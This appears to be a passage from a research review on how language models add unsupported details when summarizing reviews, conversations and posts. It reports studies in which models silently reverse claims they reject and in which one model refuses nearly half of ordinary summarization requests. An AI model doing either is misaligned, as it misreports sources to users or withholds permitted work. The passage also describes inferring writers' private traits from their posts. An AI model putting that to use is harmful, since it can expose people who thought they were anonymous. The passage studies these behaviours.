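Researchers have also looked inside models to see how remembered facts and the source text interact. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. *Attention* moves information between token positions, and a *feed-forward* block transforms the information at each position. Earlier research linked copying to certain attention units, called heads, and the recall of facts largely to the feed-forward blocks.

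*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model copies a fact from its prompt or recalls the one it learned in training. Each of 10,000 prompts stated a false version of a fact, then repeated the statement without its ending. One said that Google developed the iPhone and ended with "iPhone was developed by". The main model was GPT-2 small (12 layers, 117 million weights). The copied answer, "Google" in this example, ranked above the remembered one, "Apple", in 96 percent of cases.

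The researchers converted the model's internal state after each layer into scores for "Apple" and "Google". In the early layers, information about "Apple" was strongest at the word "iPhone", and information about "Google" was strongest at the word "Google". Attention then carried both to the end of the prompt, where the next word would go. Both scores rose from layer to layer, but "Google" scored clearly higher only after the fifth layer.

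The most active attention heads all drew on the position of "Google", including those that favored the true answer, "Apple". The heads that favored "Apple" did so mainly by lowering the score of "Google". A review that doesn't name the cast contains no rival name whose score the heads could lower. Whatever makes "Lady Gaga" probable in that case must therefore work at least partly differently from what Ortu and colleagues observed.

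Farahani and colleagues found a similar dependence on the rival word. They directly changed the internal states of three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. A small change could make a model copy a word from the text. A change that made it answer from memory instead had to be ten times as large, worked only at the position of the word it would otherwise have copied, and made the output less fluent. Copying is therefore easy to trigger, but only when the text contains a suitable word.

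The basic pattern also appears in a larger model, but some details differ. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.1 8B and found that the competition developed later in the network. Repetition in the original prompts had artificially strengthened copying, and the many examples about cars and technology had influenced the results. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that, in every model family they tested, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the layers. They cite a 2025 study in which attention heads that had promoted the remembered answer switched to promoting the answer in the text when the conflict changed slightly. So a model is unlikely to have one fixed component that adds remembered facts.

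Most of this research treats memory and source as the two ends of a single scale. A scale of that kind cannot distinguish a sentence that draws heavily on both from one that draws on neither. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, measured the two separately. They found one direction in a model's internal state that tracked use of the source and another that tracked use of memory. If $c_i$ and $p_i$ are the strengths of the two at token $i$, the share due to memory is

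$$\alpha_i^{p} = \frac{p_i}{c_i + p_i}.$$

People marked the hallucinated passages in a set of responses by Llama-3.1-8B, including summaries. By this measure, memory's share averaged 54 percent in responses with hallucinations and 51 percent in those without. The difference is small, but reliance on memory does seem to cause some hallucinations, since strengthening the source direction and weakening the memory direction reduced the number of hallucinated responses from 243 to 193 out of 450. Most hallucinations remained, so reliance on memory along this one direction cannot explain all of them.

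Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, report that models summarizing news directed less of their attention to the preceding text when their summaries were hallucinated than when they were faithful. The same measure did not separate true from false answers in a test of general knowledge. The result for summaries is a correlation, and the measure does not distinguish a name that the model added from one that it changed.

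### How training teaches a model to add facts

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) tested small models trained on anonymized text, which contained no names. One with 3 billion weights answered 3.8 percent of questions correctly on a test of remembered facts, compared with 40.3 percent for the same design trained on ordinary text. When small models of this kind answered from a supplied passage, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did in ordinary models. A model can evidently learn to read without learning facts such as who starred in a film, though no widely used model works this way.

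Later training affects whether a model uses remembered facts in a summary. Training on example summaries, as in the Maynez study, rewards a model for reproducing those summaries, including any facts that the source lacks. Suppose an example summary gives a film's year and the review does not. The model can make that year more probable only by recalling it or by guessing it from other clues. Training rewards either one and penalizes leaving the year out.

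Longpre and colleagues produced the same effect in an experiment. They trained versions of T5 on passages of varying relevance. The less often the passages contained the answers, the more the model later ignored passages that did and answered from memory instead. Training only on passages that contained the answer lowered the memorization ratio. So did adding examples with substituted answers, which the model could not get right from memory. On familiar questions, adding these examples reduced the ratio from 29.5 to 2.6 percent.

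Most current models also learn from preferences. People, or another model, compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. One common method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), reduces

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $x$ is the request with its source, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_0$ the model before this stage, $\beta$ a positive constant and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In effect, the method makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less so. It has no separate term for faithfulness, so faithfulness affects training only if it influenced which response was preferred. A summary that adds the correct title and cast can look more informative than one without them,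 and a rater who does not check it against the review may well prefer it. Preferences could plausibly reward added facts in this way, but this is a conjecture about how raters behave.

This later training can make models more or less reliant on memory, evidently depending on what it contains. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after it and found that reliance on memory fell by an average of 13 percentage points in Qwen3 models and rose by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral. On book authorship, the closest of their topics to film credits, the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 moved 60 points toward the text and the Ministral model of the same size moved 62 points toward memory. Du and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions accepted users' false claims less often overall.

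### Alignment training and claims a model rejects

Training meant to make models safe can also change how they report a text. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were alike except that one made a claim that models accept and the other made a contrary claim. The topics included health misinformation, social bias, ordinary facts, mathematics and political opinion. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarize both documents in each pair. This tests whether a model alters what a source contains, which they distinguish from adding something it lacks.

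They scored each model by the difference

$$\Delta = \text{faithful}(\text{accepted claim}) - \text{faithful}(\text{rejected claim}),$$

in percentage points. Another model judged the summaries, and a summary that reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer still counted as faithful. Every version of every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Larger models generally had larger gaps. Llama 3.1 went from 7.2 points with 8 billion weights to 26.1 with 70 billion. The largest gap belonged to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which faithfully summarized 66.7 percent of the documents whose claims it rejected.

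The gap grew most during preference training. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, the gap was 4.2 points after training on example responses and 31.2 points after direct preference optimization (DPO). The kind of error changed too. On safety-related documents with rejected claims, the share of summaries that reversed the claim without notice rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent.

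The subtitle of *Emergent Unfaithfulness* describes models that "silently override" the task, which fits Tulu better than Claude. On the same kind of document, Claude reversed the claim without notice only 1.3 percent of the time. It refused outright 46.6 percent of the time, which fails the user but doesn't misreport the writer.

Zahraei and colleagues also tested whether safety data was the cause by training their own models with and without it. Removing it made summaries of safety-related documents 7.5 points more faithful after DPO. But the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, and faithfulness on factual and mathematical documents got slightly worse. Safety data therefore explains part of the problem on safety topics but little of the overall gap. The gap fell much more, from 21.6 to 10.7 points, when the researchers rebuilt the preference comparisons so that faithful summaries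 of rejected claims won, and repeated only the DPO stage.

The documents in the main test were formal reports that presented each claim as the finding of a large study, so the team also tested 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. Seven models gave unfaithful summaries of 37 to 46 percent of the posts. The posts had no true counterparts, so these figures do not show how much of the unfaithfulness came from disagreement with the claims. Silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 responses. The usual fault was hedging, such as writing that someone "claims" what the post asserted. Counting that as an error seems strict for user content, where "the writer claims" can be an accurate description of a post.

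The gap depended heavily on the topic. When the researchers asked for a one-sentence answer based on each document, the gap across 19 open models averaged 30.6 points for safety-related claims, 9.5 for facts and mathematics, and 0.5 for matters of opinion. A reviewer's mistaken claim about an Oscar is factual, so a model has some tendency to correct it, but it has much less tendency to change the reviewer's opinion of the film.

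## Which inputs and requests lead a model to add details

When a source leaves something out, a model can leave it out too or fill the gap. How many gaps a summary has to fill depends on how much the source contains and how much the request asks for. Suppose the source supplies $K$ different details and the summary contains $n$ different details, with $n$ larger than $K$. The share of unsupported details is then at least

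$$1 - \frac{K}{n}.$$

A short source keeps $K$ small, while a request for particular facts or for a long summary raises $n$. The model can avoid adding details only by repeating itself, staying vague, stopping early, or saying that the source lacks the information.

### Very short reviews

In *RDRec*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2024) noticed that a model sometimes invented details when a product review was very short. They were building a recommender from Amazon reviews of sports, beauty and toy products, and had given each review to Llama-2-7b, a small open model from Meta, with the instruction "Use two sentences to explain the user's preference and the item's attributes". In their only example, the model credited the item with engaging storylines, immersive sound effects and smooth gameplay. They gave no rate, although their three datasets hold about 660,000 reviews.

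To see how the request produces such an answer, suppose the whole review is "Great fun, thanks!" The model might reply:

> The user enjoys fun games to play with friends. The item has colorful artwork, simple rules and high replay value.

This example is hypothetical. The reviewer supplied one detail, that the item was fun, and the reply contains about six, so at least five-sixths are unsupported. Even calling the item a game is a guess, since it could have been a trampoline. A supported reply would have to break the requested format and report that the reviewer enjoyed the item but did not describe it.

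A longer review doesn't necessarily prevent added details. Wang and colleagues also show the model's answer to a 27-word review. The reviewer found the item cute for a nephew who loves trucks, but wouldn't bother with it unless a child was really into "the book" or construction. The model described a colorful picture book that teaches children about construction vehicles, though the reviewer had mentioned no colors, pictures or teaching. The item may not even have been a book, because another customer called it a "fun little toy to match the book". Wang and colleagues present the answer as a good one because it describes the item more objectively than the reviewer did. However, most of the review was about the nephew, while the request was for a sentence about the item.

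Llama-2-7b dates from 2023, but newer models also infer unsupported details from brief texts. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) examined models that decide from a title and abstract whether a paper belongs in a literature review. In one case, a model repeatedly inferred an educational setting that neither the title nor the abstract indicated, and so included papers it should have rejected. This is the same kind of error, although the paper again gives no rate for it and an abstract contains far more information than a three-word review.

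### Questions the source does not answer

A source of any length can lack the fact needed to answer a request. The company Cresta makes a tool that answers business questions about customer-service calls with a one-sentence claim about each conversation. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model was asked what the customer had called about, but the transcript contained only a voicemail. The model answered that the customer had called about the management system. Shin and colleagues suspect that voicemail transcripts are rare in training data. The question may also have contributed, because it assumes that a customer stated a reason for calling, and the right answer has to reject that assumption.

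*FECT* is also a set of such claims about synthetic conversations written to resemble real ones. Annotators agreed on whether the conversation supported the claim for 410 claims, of which 65 (16 percent) were unsupported. The set excludes another 84 claims because people could reasonably judge them either way. These figures cover every kind of error, so they don't show how often missing information was the cause. Forms with fixed fields press a model to supply an answer, as questions do. For example, *EchoTrace* (2026) reports that a model generating profiles of film viewers got 93 percent of their occupations wrong.

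An obvious remedy is to let the model report that information is missing. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Single to Multi*, using news articles and conversations that GPT-4o had written around known facts. They asked five models to summarize what a set of documents contained about a subtopic, and to write "No insights found" if there was nothing. In 250 modified cases, the documents were related to the subtopic but contained nothing about it. They compare this to asking for a summary of what reviewers thought of a resort's location when no reviewer mentioned it.

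The models often wrote a summary when they should have declined, GPT-3.5-Turbo up to 79 percent of the time and GPT-4o up to 44 percent. Llama 3.1 70B did best, correctly declining 71 percent of the time on news. The models generally declined less often as the number of documents grew from two to ten, perhaps because larger sets contain more material that looks relevant. The figures count all failures to decline, so they may include summaries that reported real but off-topic material instead of inventing details.

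The same caution applies to the study's best-known result, that up to 45 percent of the content in news summaries and 75 percent in conversation summaries was hallucinated. Belem and colleagues counted a bullet point as hallucinated if it matched none of the known facts about the subtopic, even if it was only vague, repetitive or off topic. They also read more than 700 bullet points themselves, and their percentages for news imply that only about 9 of 443 errors were fabrications, points that the documents contradicted or did not support. Distorted details were more common, making up 9 to 37 percent of errors, depending on the model.

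*HALoGEN* (2025) reports a similar result. Of 100 summary statements it had flagged as hallucinated, 17 added information from outside the source, and 11 of those came from a single small model, OLMo 7B. Capable models therefore seem to rarely invent details when they summarize documents full of relevant facts, but a brief review gives them far fewer facts to use.

Belem and colleagues also tried to clean up finished summaries of two documents. The best method was to keep only the first five bullet points. For GPT-4o's news summaries, this lowered the hallucination rate by 6.1 percentage points, but it also lowered coverage, the share of relevant facts included, by 4.7 points. In another method, GPT-4o mini discarded a point unless it was at least 80 percent sure the point was on topic. That lowered the hallucination rate by only 1.9 points and coverage by 8.6 points. For conversations, keeping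 the first five points lowered the hallucination rate by 2.2 points and coverage by 4.6 points. Most of the errors were vague or off-topic points, so these results are weak evidence of how well either method removes invented facts.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models do not necessarily decline more readily, at least in question answering. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that training models to reason made them 24 percent worse on average at withholding an answer, and that making models larger helped little.

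### Things the speakers left unsaid

People also leave out what their listeners already know. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that cooperative speakers give as much information as a conversation needs and no more. For example, parents deciding who will pick up their son have no reason to mention that he is their son.

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) uses the term *circumstantial inference* for a detail that a model infers from circumstantial evidence in a conversation, without direct evidence. In one of the paper's dialogues, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and asks her to pick up Johnny because he has to work late. She can't, and reminds him that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is plausible but unsupported, because the conversation doesn't entail it.

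In the study, GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, summarized chat messages written by linguists and transcripts of spoken dialogues. Two fact-checkers marked every passage that distorted the conversation or lacked evidence in it, and a linguist sorted the errors by type. About 23 percent of GPT-4's summaries contained an error. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38 percent of the two models' errors, but only 1 percent of the errors by BART, an older summarizer trained on example summaries. More than half of BART's errors were logical errors, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced "not", compared with 17 percent of the newer models' errors.

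These percentages are shares of errors, and GPT-4 made errors in fewer summaries than BART did. That difference alone could not produce a gap of 38 to 1, so the newer models almost certainly made more of these inferences. The researchers separately counted facts that models recalled from outside the conversation. For example, one summary said "Joe Biden" where the speaker had mentioned only "Biden".

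People make such inferences too. *Don't Believe Everything You Read* (Vakharia, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) includes a chat in which Chuck asks to order a restaurant's seafood tagliatelle, which he has been dreaming about since his last visit. The summary, written by a linguist for the dataset, states that the restaurant's tagliatelle is very good. Vakharia and colleagues describe the dataset's human summaries as free of hallucinations, yet this one presents an inference from Chuck's craving as a fact about the food.

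Later evidence on how often models do this is inconclusive. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, o1 and o3 on the same collection of chat messages. An automatic judge gave their summaries average factuality scores between 4.94 and 5 out of 5, and scores for summaries of Reddit posts were almost as high. The newer models may well make fewer errors, but the scores could also be high because the judge accepted details like "their son" as sensible readings. Ferracane and colleagues found that automatic detectors had trouble with this kind of error.

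How reasonable a circumstantial inference is depends partly on how well the text rules out the alternatives. Greg and Betsy share responsibility for Johnny, who is in kindergarten, so "their son" is a good guess, although he could be a grandson or a nephew who lives with them. The inference in another example from the study is weaker. Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. Ferracane and colleagues consider this plausible too, but Greg uses the same word for the woman he shares childcare with. "Honey" fits a daughter, a son or a spouse about equally well, so "daughter" must come mostly from the model's learned associations about families.

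Inferred details also differ in how much harm they could do. Ferracane and colleagues point out that inferring diabetes from a patient's talk about blood sugar is more serious than inferring a family relationship.

Claims about feelings and reasons are especially hard to settle. Of the 84 disputed claims in *FECT*, 31 concerned a customer's feelings and 53 concerned a relation between two things, such as a choice and its cause. Annotators agreed that a customer who said "That's great news!" was satisfied, but disagreed about whether a customer who was "concerned" about a missing insurance card was frustrated. They also disagreed about whether a customer had chosen a plan for its comprehensive coverage. The customer was happy with the coverage but was also moving, which could equally have been the reason.

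Shin and colleagues found that annotators could agree when a particular message implied the claim, but tended to disagree when they had to add their own assumptions. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.28 without guidance and 0.58 with a detailed guideline. It reached 0.82 only after the team removed the disputed claims.

One practical test for a detail in a summary of user content is whether someone could point to the words that imply it. In the review of *A Star Is Born*, "I cried" implies that the film moved the reviewer, but nothing in the review implies that the reviewer loved Lady Gaga. Even a reasonable inference is often unnecessary, since a summary that uses "Johnny" works as well as one that uses "their son".

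Models are also poor at choosing which unstated facts a reader needs. *What Are They Talking About?* (2025) had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write background summaries for discussions that depend on outside knowledge. On average, the summaries covered 46 percent of the key facts, and only 55 percent of the facts they included were relevant.

### Long summaries and their final sentences

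Models can treat a length limit as a target. In a preliminary test, Belem and colleagues asked four models for news summaries of no more than 300 words. All except GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to write more than the known facts required, by up to 200 words. When the researchers asked for a "concise and clear" summary instead, the summaries were 50 to 150 words shorter. The researchers suspected that the extra words increased hallucination but did not measure this effect.

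Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, measured how faithfulness changes from the beginning of a summary to its end. They gave four models Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and asked for short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of up to 30 percent of the article's length. They split each summary sentence into small factual statements, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how strongly the article supported each. They then averaged the scores within each fifth of the summary. If $f_k$ is the average for the $k$-th fifth, the drop at the end is

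$$\frac{f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_4}{4} - f_5.$$

The table gives the scores for long summaries by two of the models.

| Model and article length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
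| Mistral 7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

For Llama, the drop ranged from 0.03 to 0.12 across the eight article lengths. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also became less faithful toward the end of their summaries, while Mistral mostly did not. Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o mini declined in short summaries too, but less steeply. Llama's long summaries of scientific papers, medical papers and government reports also became less faithful toward the end. The scoring model often gives correct paraphrases a score below 1, so a score of 0.61 does not mean that 39 percent of the statements were false or invented. A separate evaluation with GPT-4 rated Llama's long summaries 79 to 87 percent faithful overall.

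Running out of source material probably didn't cause the decline, because these summaries were less than a third as long as their sources. The decline also doesn't seem inherent to summarizing. In a comparison on news articles, human-written summaries declined in the middle but recovered by the end, while Llama's kept declining.

Yang and colleagues suspect that a model relies more on its own earlier sentences as the summary grows. In Llama, the last sentence of the summary received nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, while in Mistral all three received similar amounts. This fits their explanation, but it is only a correlation drawn from just two models.

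Belem and colleagues found the same trend with a different method. Later bullet points were generally less accurate than earlier ones for all five models, in both conversations and news. The first three points didn't fit this trend, because models often opened with general remarks that matched no particular fact. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to end with one or two "takeaway" points. The pattern appears in several model families, though Mistral is an exception.

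Yang and colleagues reduced the drop at the end most, from 0.10 to 0.02, by having Llama summarize an article in parts and then merge the results. This could help with a long discussion thread, but a three-sentence review can't be usefully divided. For a text that short, asking for a shorter summary leaves the model fewer gaps to fill.

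## Facts inferred about the person who wrote the content

A summary usually has to refer to the writer, and in English the choice of pronoun can add a fact. The reviewer of *A Star Is Born* wrote "I cried". A model that turns this into "She cried" has given the reviewer a gender. Models also supply ages, nationalities and occupations, sometimes from clues in the text and sometimes from little more than a stereotype.

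### Evidence and stereotypes

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a good clue. A commuter complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn", a maneuver particularly common in Melbourne. GPT-4 correctly placed the writer there. Few people elsewhere would write that comment, but it doesn't entail that the writer lives in Melbourne, so a summary that named the city would still contain an unsupported detail.

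"I cried" is a much weaker clue. Counting only men and women, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the reviewer is a woman:

$$\frac{P(\text{woman} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{man} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{woman})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{man})}.$$

Suppose that 40 percent of a site's reviewers are women and that women mention crying twice as often as men do. The odds that a reviewer who mentions crying is a woman are then 4 to 3, so a summary that calls the reviewer "she" would be right about 57 percent of the time. A model that assumed women mention crying ten times as often would estimate 87 percent. That assumption would be a stereotype rather than evidence. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, define stereotypes as overgeneralizations about a person based on the person's demographic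 group.

As with the remakes, a model that always chooses the more likely answer makes errors in only one direction, even if its estimates are accurate. Here, if a reviewer cried, the model would always call them a woman, although three in seven of these reviewers are men.

Neplenbroek and her coauthors tested whether stereotypes influence a model's assumptions about users who have already stated their demographic group. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on three small open models. In some, the user stated a gender, age, race or social class and then asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or traits stereotypically linked to another group. For example, a man asked about clothing design. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's assumptions about the user from its internal state.

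When users gave no information about themselves, all three models made assumptions about them based on stereotypes, especially about gender and race. For several groups, they did so even when the user had stated a different identity. The researchers argue that a model should remember what users say about themselves and otherwise stay neutral. The same rule would suit summaries, which can call the writer "the reviewer".

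### Nationalities guessed from names

Earlier summarization systems made such guesses even when the text contradicted them. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people from 15 countries, each of which gave the person's nationality. They replaced the name with that of someone from another country and changed nothing else. They counted a hallucination when the summary gave the nationality of the new name's owner instead of the one in the text.

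In one case, the French sprinter Antoine Richard was renamed "Naoki Tsukahara" in a paragraph that still called him a former athlete from France and a French champion. According to the summary, he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

The researchers tested two systems, BART and PEGASUS, both trained to summarize using the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues had studied. The table gives the percentage of summaries with a hallucinated nationality.

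| Origin of the inserted name | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Europe | 13.1 | 1.4 |
| Asia | 27.1 | 4.6 |

PEGASUS made fewer of these errors than BART, largely because it copied more. The passages it copied from the source averaged about 8.5 tokens, compared with 2 for BART. A system that copies "a former athlete from France" is less likely to change the country. But both systems made the most errors with Asian names.

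The inserted names belonged to real people with Wikipedia pages, so the systems might have been recalling facts about them. To check, Ladhak and colleagues inserted names from outside Wikipedia. BART still hallucinated a nationality, evidently from the name alone, for 26 percent of Chinese names and 32 percent of Vietnamese names, but only 4 percent of German names and 2 percent of French names.

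They also had the underlying models complete sentences of the form "[Name] is a citizen of" before any training on summaries. BART chose the expected country for 71 percent of Asian names and 14 percent of names from the Americas. The more reliably a model linked a country's names to that country, the more often its summaries hallucinated that nationality, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 for both systems. One possible reason is that Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese are each spoken mainly in one country, while Swahili, for instance, is a national language in both Kenya and Tanzania.

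BART's overall rate of nationality errors was 12.9 percent when training it to summarize adjusted all its weights, 6.7 percent when training adjusted only a small added set, and 4.6 percent when it adjusted only the last layer. The distribution of errors across countries stayed essentially the same. *AdvSumm* (2025) also found high error rates for Asian names in BART and lowered them with a different training method, though the rate rose slightly for a few pairs of countries.

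BART and PEGASUS are far weaker than current models, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. However, the test was easy in one respect, because every text stated the right answer, whereas a review signed with a Korean name rarely gives the reviewer's nationality.

### Accurate inferences from people's posts

Inferences about writers can also be right, which creates a privacy problem. Staab and colleagues gathered 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, from forums where people were likely to reveal personal information. The researchers read the comments and recorded what they could tell about eight attributes of each user, then asked nine models to infer the same attributes. The best model, GPT-4, matched the researchers' labels 85.5 percent of the time on its first guess and 95.2 percent within three guesses.

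The model's first guesses were most accurate for sex (98 percent), place of birth (93) and relationship status (92). They were less accurate for location (86), age (78), occupation (72), education (68) and income (63).

These figures apply only where a careful reader could find an answer. The researchers scored GPT-4 on the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain", about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 users and eight attributes. For occupation, the test covered only 74 users. The results don't show how accurate GPT-4 would have been in the remaining cases, where the comments gave readers less evidence. The labels were also the readers' judgments, not the users' own statements.

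Staab and colleagues used commercial software to delete places, organizations, dates, ages and other identifying terms, but GPT-4 still inferred the right location for about 55 percent of the labels. They also cite earlier research showing that location, gender and date of birth are enough to single out half of the US population. A summary that mentions "a woman in Melbourne" could therefore expose a writer who thought the post was anonymous, but only if the inference were correct.

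The most recent follow-up, *GraphProfiler* (2026), turns a user's posts into a network of facts, each traceable to its source, and cites evidence for over 98 percent of its predictions. It inferred the right attributes 86.7 percent of the time on SynthPAI, a set of synthetic posts, and 84.6 percent of the time on PANDORA, a set of Reddit comments. Removing the cited posts lowered its success much more than removing the same number of random posts, so some of its inferences depended on the evidence it cited. A prediction that didn't change when its evidence was removed would look more like a guess.

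Accuracy is much lower when researchers don't select for text that contains clues. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, gave Kimi K2.6, a large recent model, 7,481 real chatbot conversations with people who had reported their own traits. For each of seven traits, they compared the model with a rule that always gives the most common answer.

The model beat the rule on only two of the seven traits. It scored 58.6 on gender, against 49.8 for the rule, and 70.4 on English proficiency, against 58.9. On education it scored 33.0, against 59.7 for the rule. It too often chose common groups such as men, native speakers and people aged 18 to 34. The researchers had turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs, which may have lowered its scores. Each conversation also contained less information than a long posting history. But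 a single review usually contains even less, so this test is probably a better guide to how well a model can infer a reviewer's traits.

### An age for a patient whose age was missing

Models also add personal details about people other than the writer. Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, had seven small open models summarize hospital discharge reports for patients. The reports had identifying details removed, and one about a man with esophageal cancer began "year old male", with no number before it. Qwen2.5's summary called him a "45-year-old male".

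The wording of the report probably led to the error, since a number nearly always comes before "year old". Nothing in the report suggested 45, and it was an unlikely guess because most people with this cancer are over 60. A patient would notice a wrong age, but another reader could easily assume it came from the hospital's records.

The researchers counted unsupported facts in 100 summaries from each model. DeepSeek-v2 had the fewest (46) and Phi3 the most (150), while Qwen2.5 had 92. Those totals include invented conditions, procedures and medications, so they don't measure how often models made up an age.

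### Profiles inferred from viewing histories

Some recommender systems explicitly prompt a language model for users' personal details. In *LLMRec*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) have a model write user profiles with attributes missing from the original data, then use the profiles as input to a recommender. They present this partly as a way to complete profiles left incomplete by privacy concerns.

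*EchoTrace* tested how accurate such profiles are. Using LLMRec's method, the researchers had GPT-4o infer the traits of 5,400 people in MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings. The model used each person's viewing history and information about the films, not anything the person had written. The dataset also records users' gender, age and occupation, so the researchers could compare the inferred traits with the recorded ones.

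They used two measures. The first, the rate of "factual errors and fabrications" (FEF), is the share of generated values that don't match the records. The second, the rate of "logical contradictions" (LC), is the share of cases in which two runs on identical input gave different values:

$$\text{FEF} = 1 - \frac{|O_{\text{LLM}} \cap O_{\text{gt}}|}{|O_{\text{LLM}}|}, \qquad \text{LC} = \frac{\sum \mathbb{I}\left[O^{(1)}_{\text{LLM}} \neq O^{(2)}_{\text{LLM}}\right]}{|O_{\text{gt}}|}.$$

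$O_{\text{LLM}}$ is the set of generated values and $O_{\text{gt}}$ is the set of recorded values. The superscripts number the two runs, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when their outputs differ and 0 when they match.

For comparison, the last column of the table gives the error rate of always picking the most common value: male, aged 25 to 34, and college or graduate student. These rates are calculated from the counts for all 6,040 people in MovieLens-1M.

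| Attribute | Wrong (FEF) | Differed between runs (LC) | Wrong if always the most common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25.4% | 1.7% | 28% |
| Age | 73.7% | 21.1% | 65% |
| Occupation | 93.2% | 15.4% | 87% |

The model did slightly better than the rule on gender and worse on age and occupation. It could evidently infer very little about a viewer's age or job from a list of films. In the Reddit study, GPT-4's 72 percent accuracy on occupation was for users whose posts gave readers a good idea of their work.

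Consistency did not indicate accuracy. The two runs agreed on about 85 percent of occupations, but only about 7 percent of the generated occupations were right, so the model gave the same wrong occupation both times for at least 77 percent of users. Asking a model twice and keeping the answers that match would not remove these errors.

The generated values also clustered around a few answers. The model labeled 85.9 percent of users male, although men make up about 72 percent of the dataset. If the 5,400 users had the same share of men, these figures and the overall error rate of 25 percent imply that the model labeled about 70 percent of the women as men. The overall error rate is much lower because most users are men and the model usually labeled men correctly.

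The model often gave the person's occupation as "film critic", which is not one of the dataset's options. The guess seems to come from associating films with people who write about them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B also gave occupations outside the list, including "film enthusiast" and "blue-collar worker".

The 93 percent figure probably overstates the error somewhat. "Blue-collar worker" could be a fair description of someone who chose the dataset's "tradesman/craftsman" option, but it wouldn't count as a match. The records may also contain mistakes, since the dataset's documentation, *MovieLens 1m*, notes that users volunteered the information and nobody checked it. Neither problem could plausibly explain most of the errors.

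### Feeding the outputs back

*EchoTrace* also simulated what happens when a system learns from its own recommendations. It divided the later part of each dataset into five periods. In each period, the system recommended as many items to each active user as that person had actually chosen, recorded the recommendations as if the user had chosen them, and retrained on the enlarged history.

The errors in the profiles persisted but barely grew. On MovieLens-1M, the share of users labeled male rose from 85.9 to 86.8 percent. In a dataset of Amazon book purchases, it fell from 12.4 to 11.9 percent. The error rate for occupation on MovieLens-1M stayed above 93 percent. *EchoTrace* describes the changes in gender labels as amplification, but they are smaller than one percentage point, and 1.7 percent of the gender labels on MovieLens-1M changed even between two identical runs.

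Larger changes appeared in A-LLMRec, a system in which a language model makes the recommendations itself. The researchers sorted its users into two groups based on how the system represented them numerically. Between the first and fifth periods, the distance between the groups' centers grew from 3.73 to 9.29. The groups had nearly identical tastes in genre, so the split did not reflect an obvious difference in preferences. For 86 to 92 percent of users, the item in their history that the model gave the most attention was one the system had added.

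In another version of the simulation, half of the added items were ones the user had actually chosen. The share of users whose most-attended item came from the system then fell to between 45 and 65 percent. This roughly matches the smaller share of recommendations among the added items, so the model may have been attending to recent items, whatever their origin.

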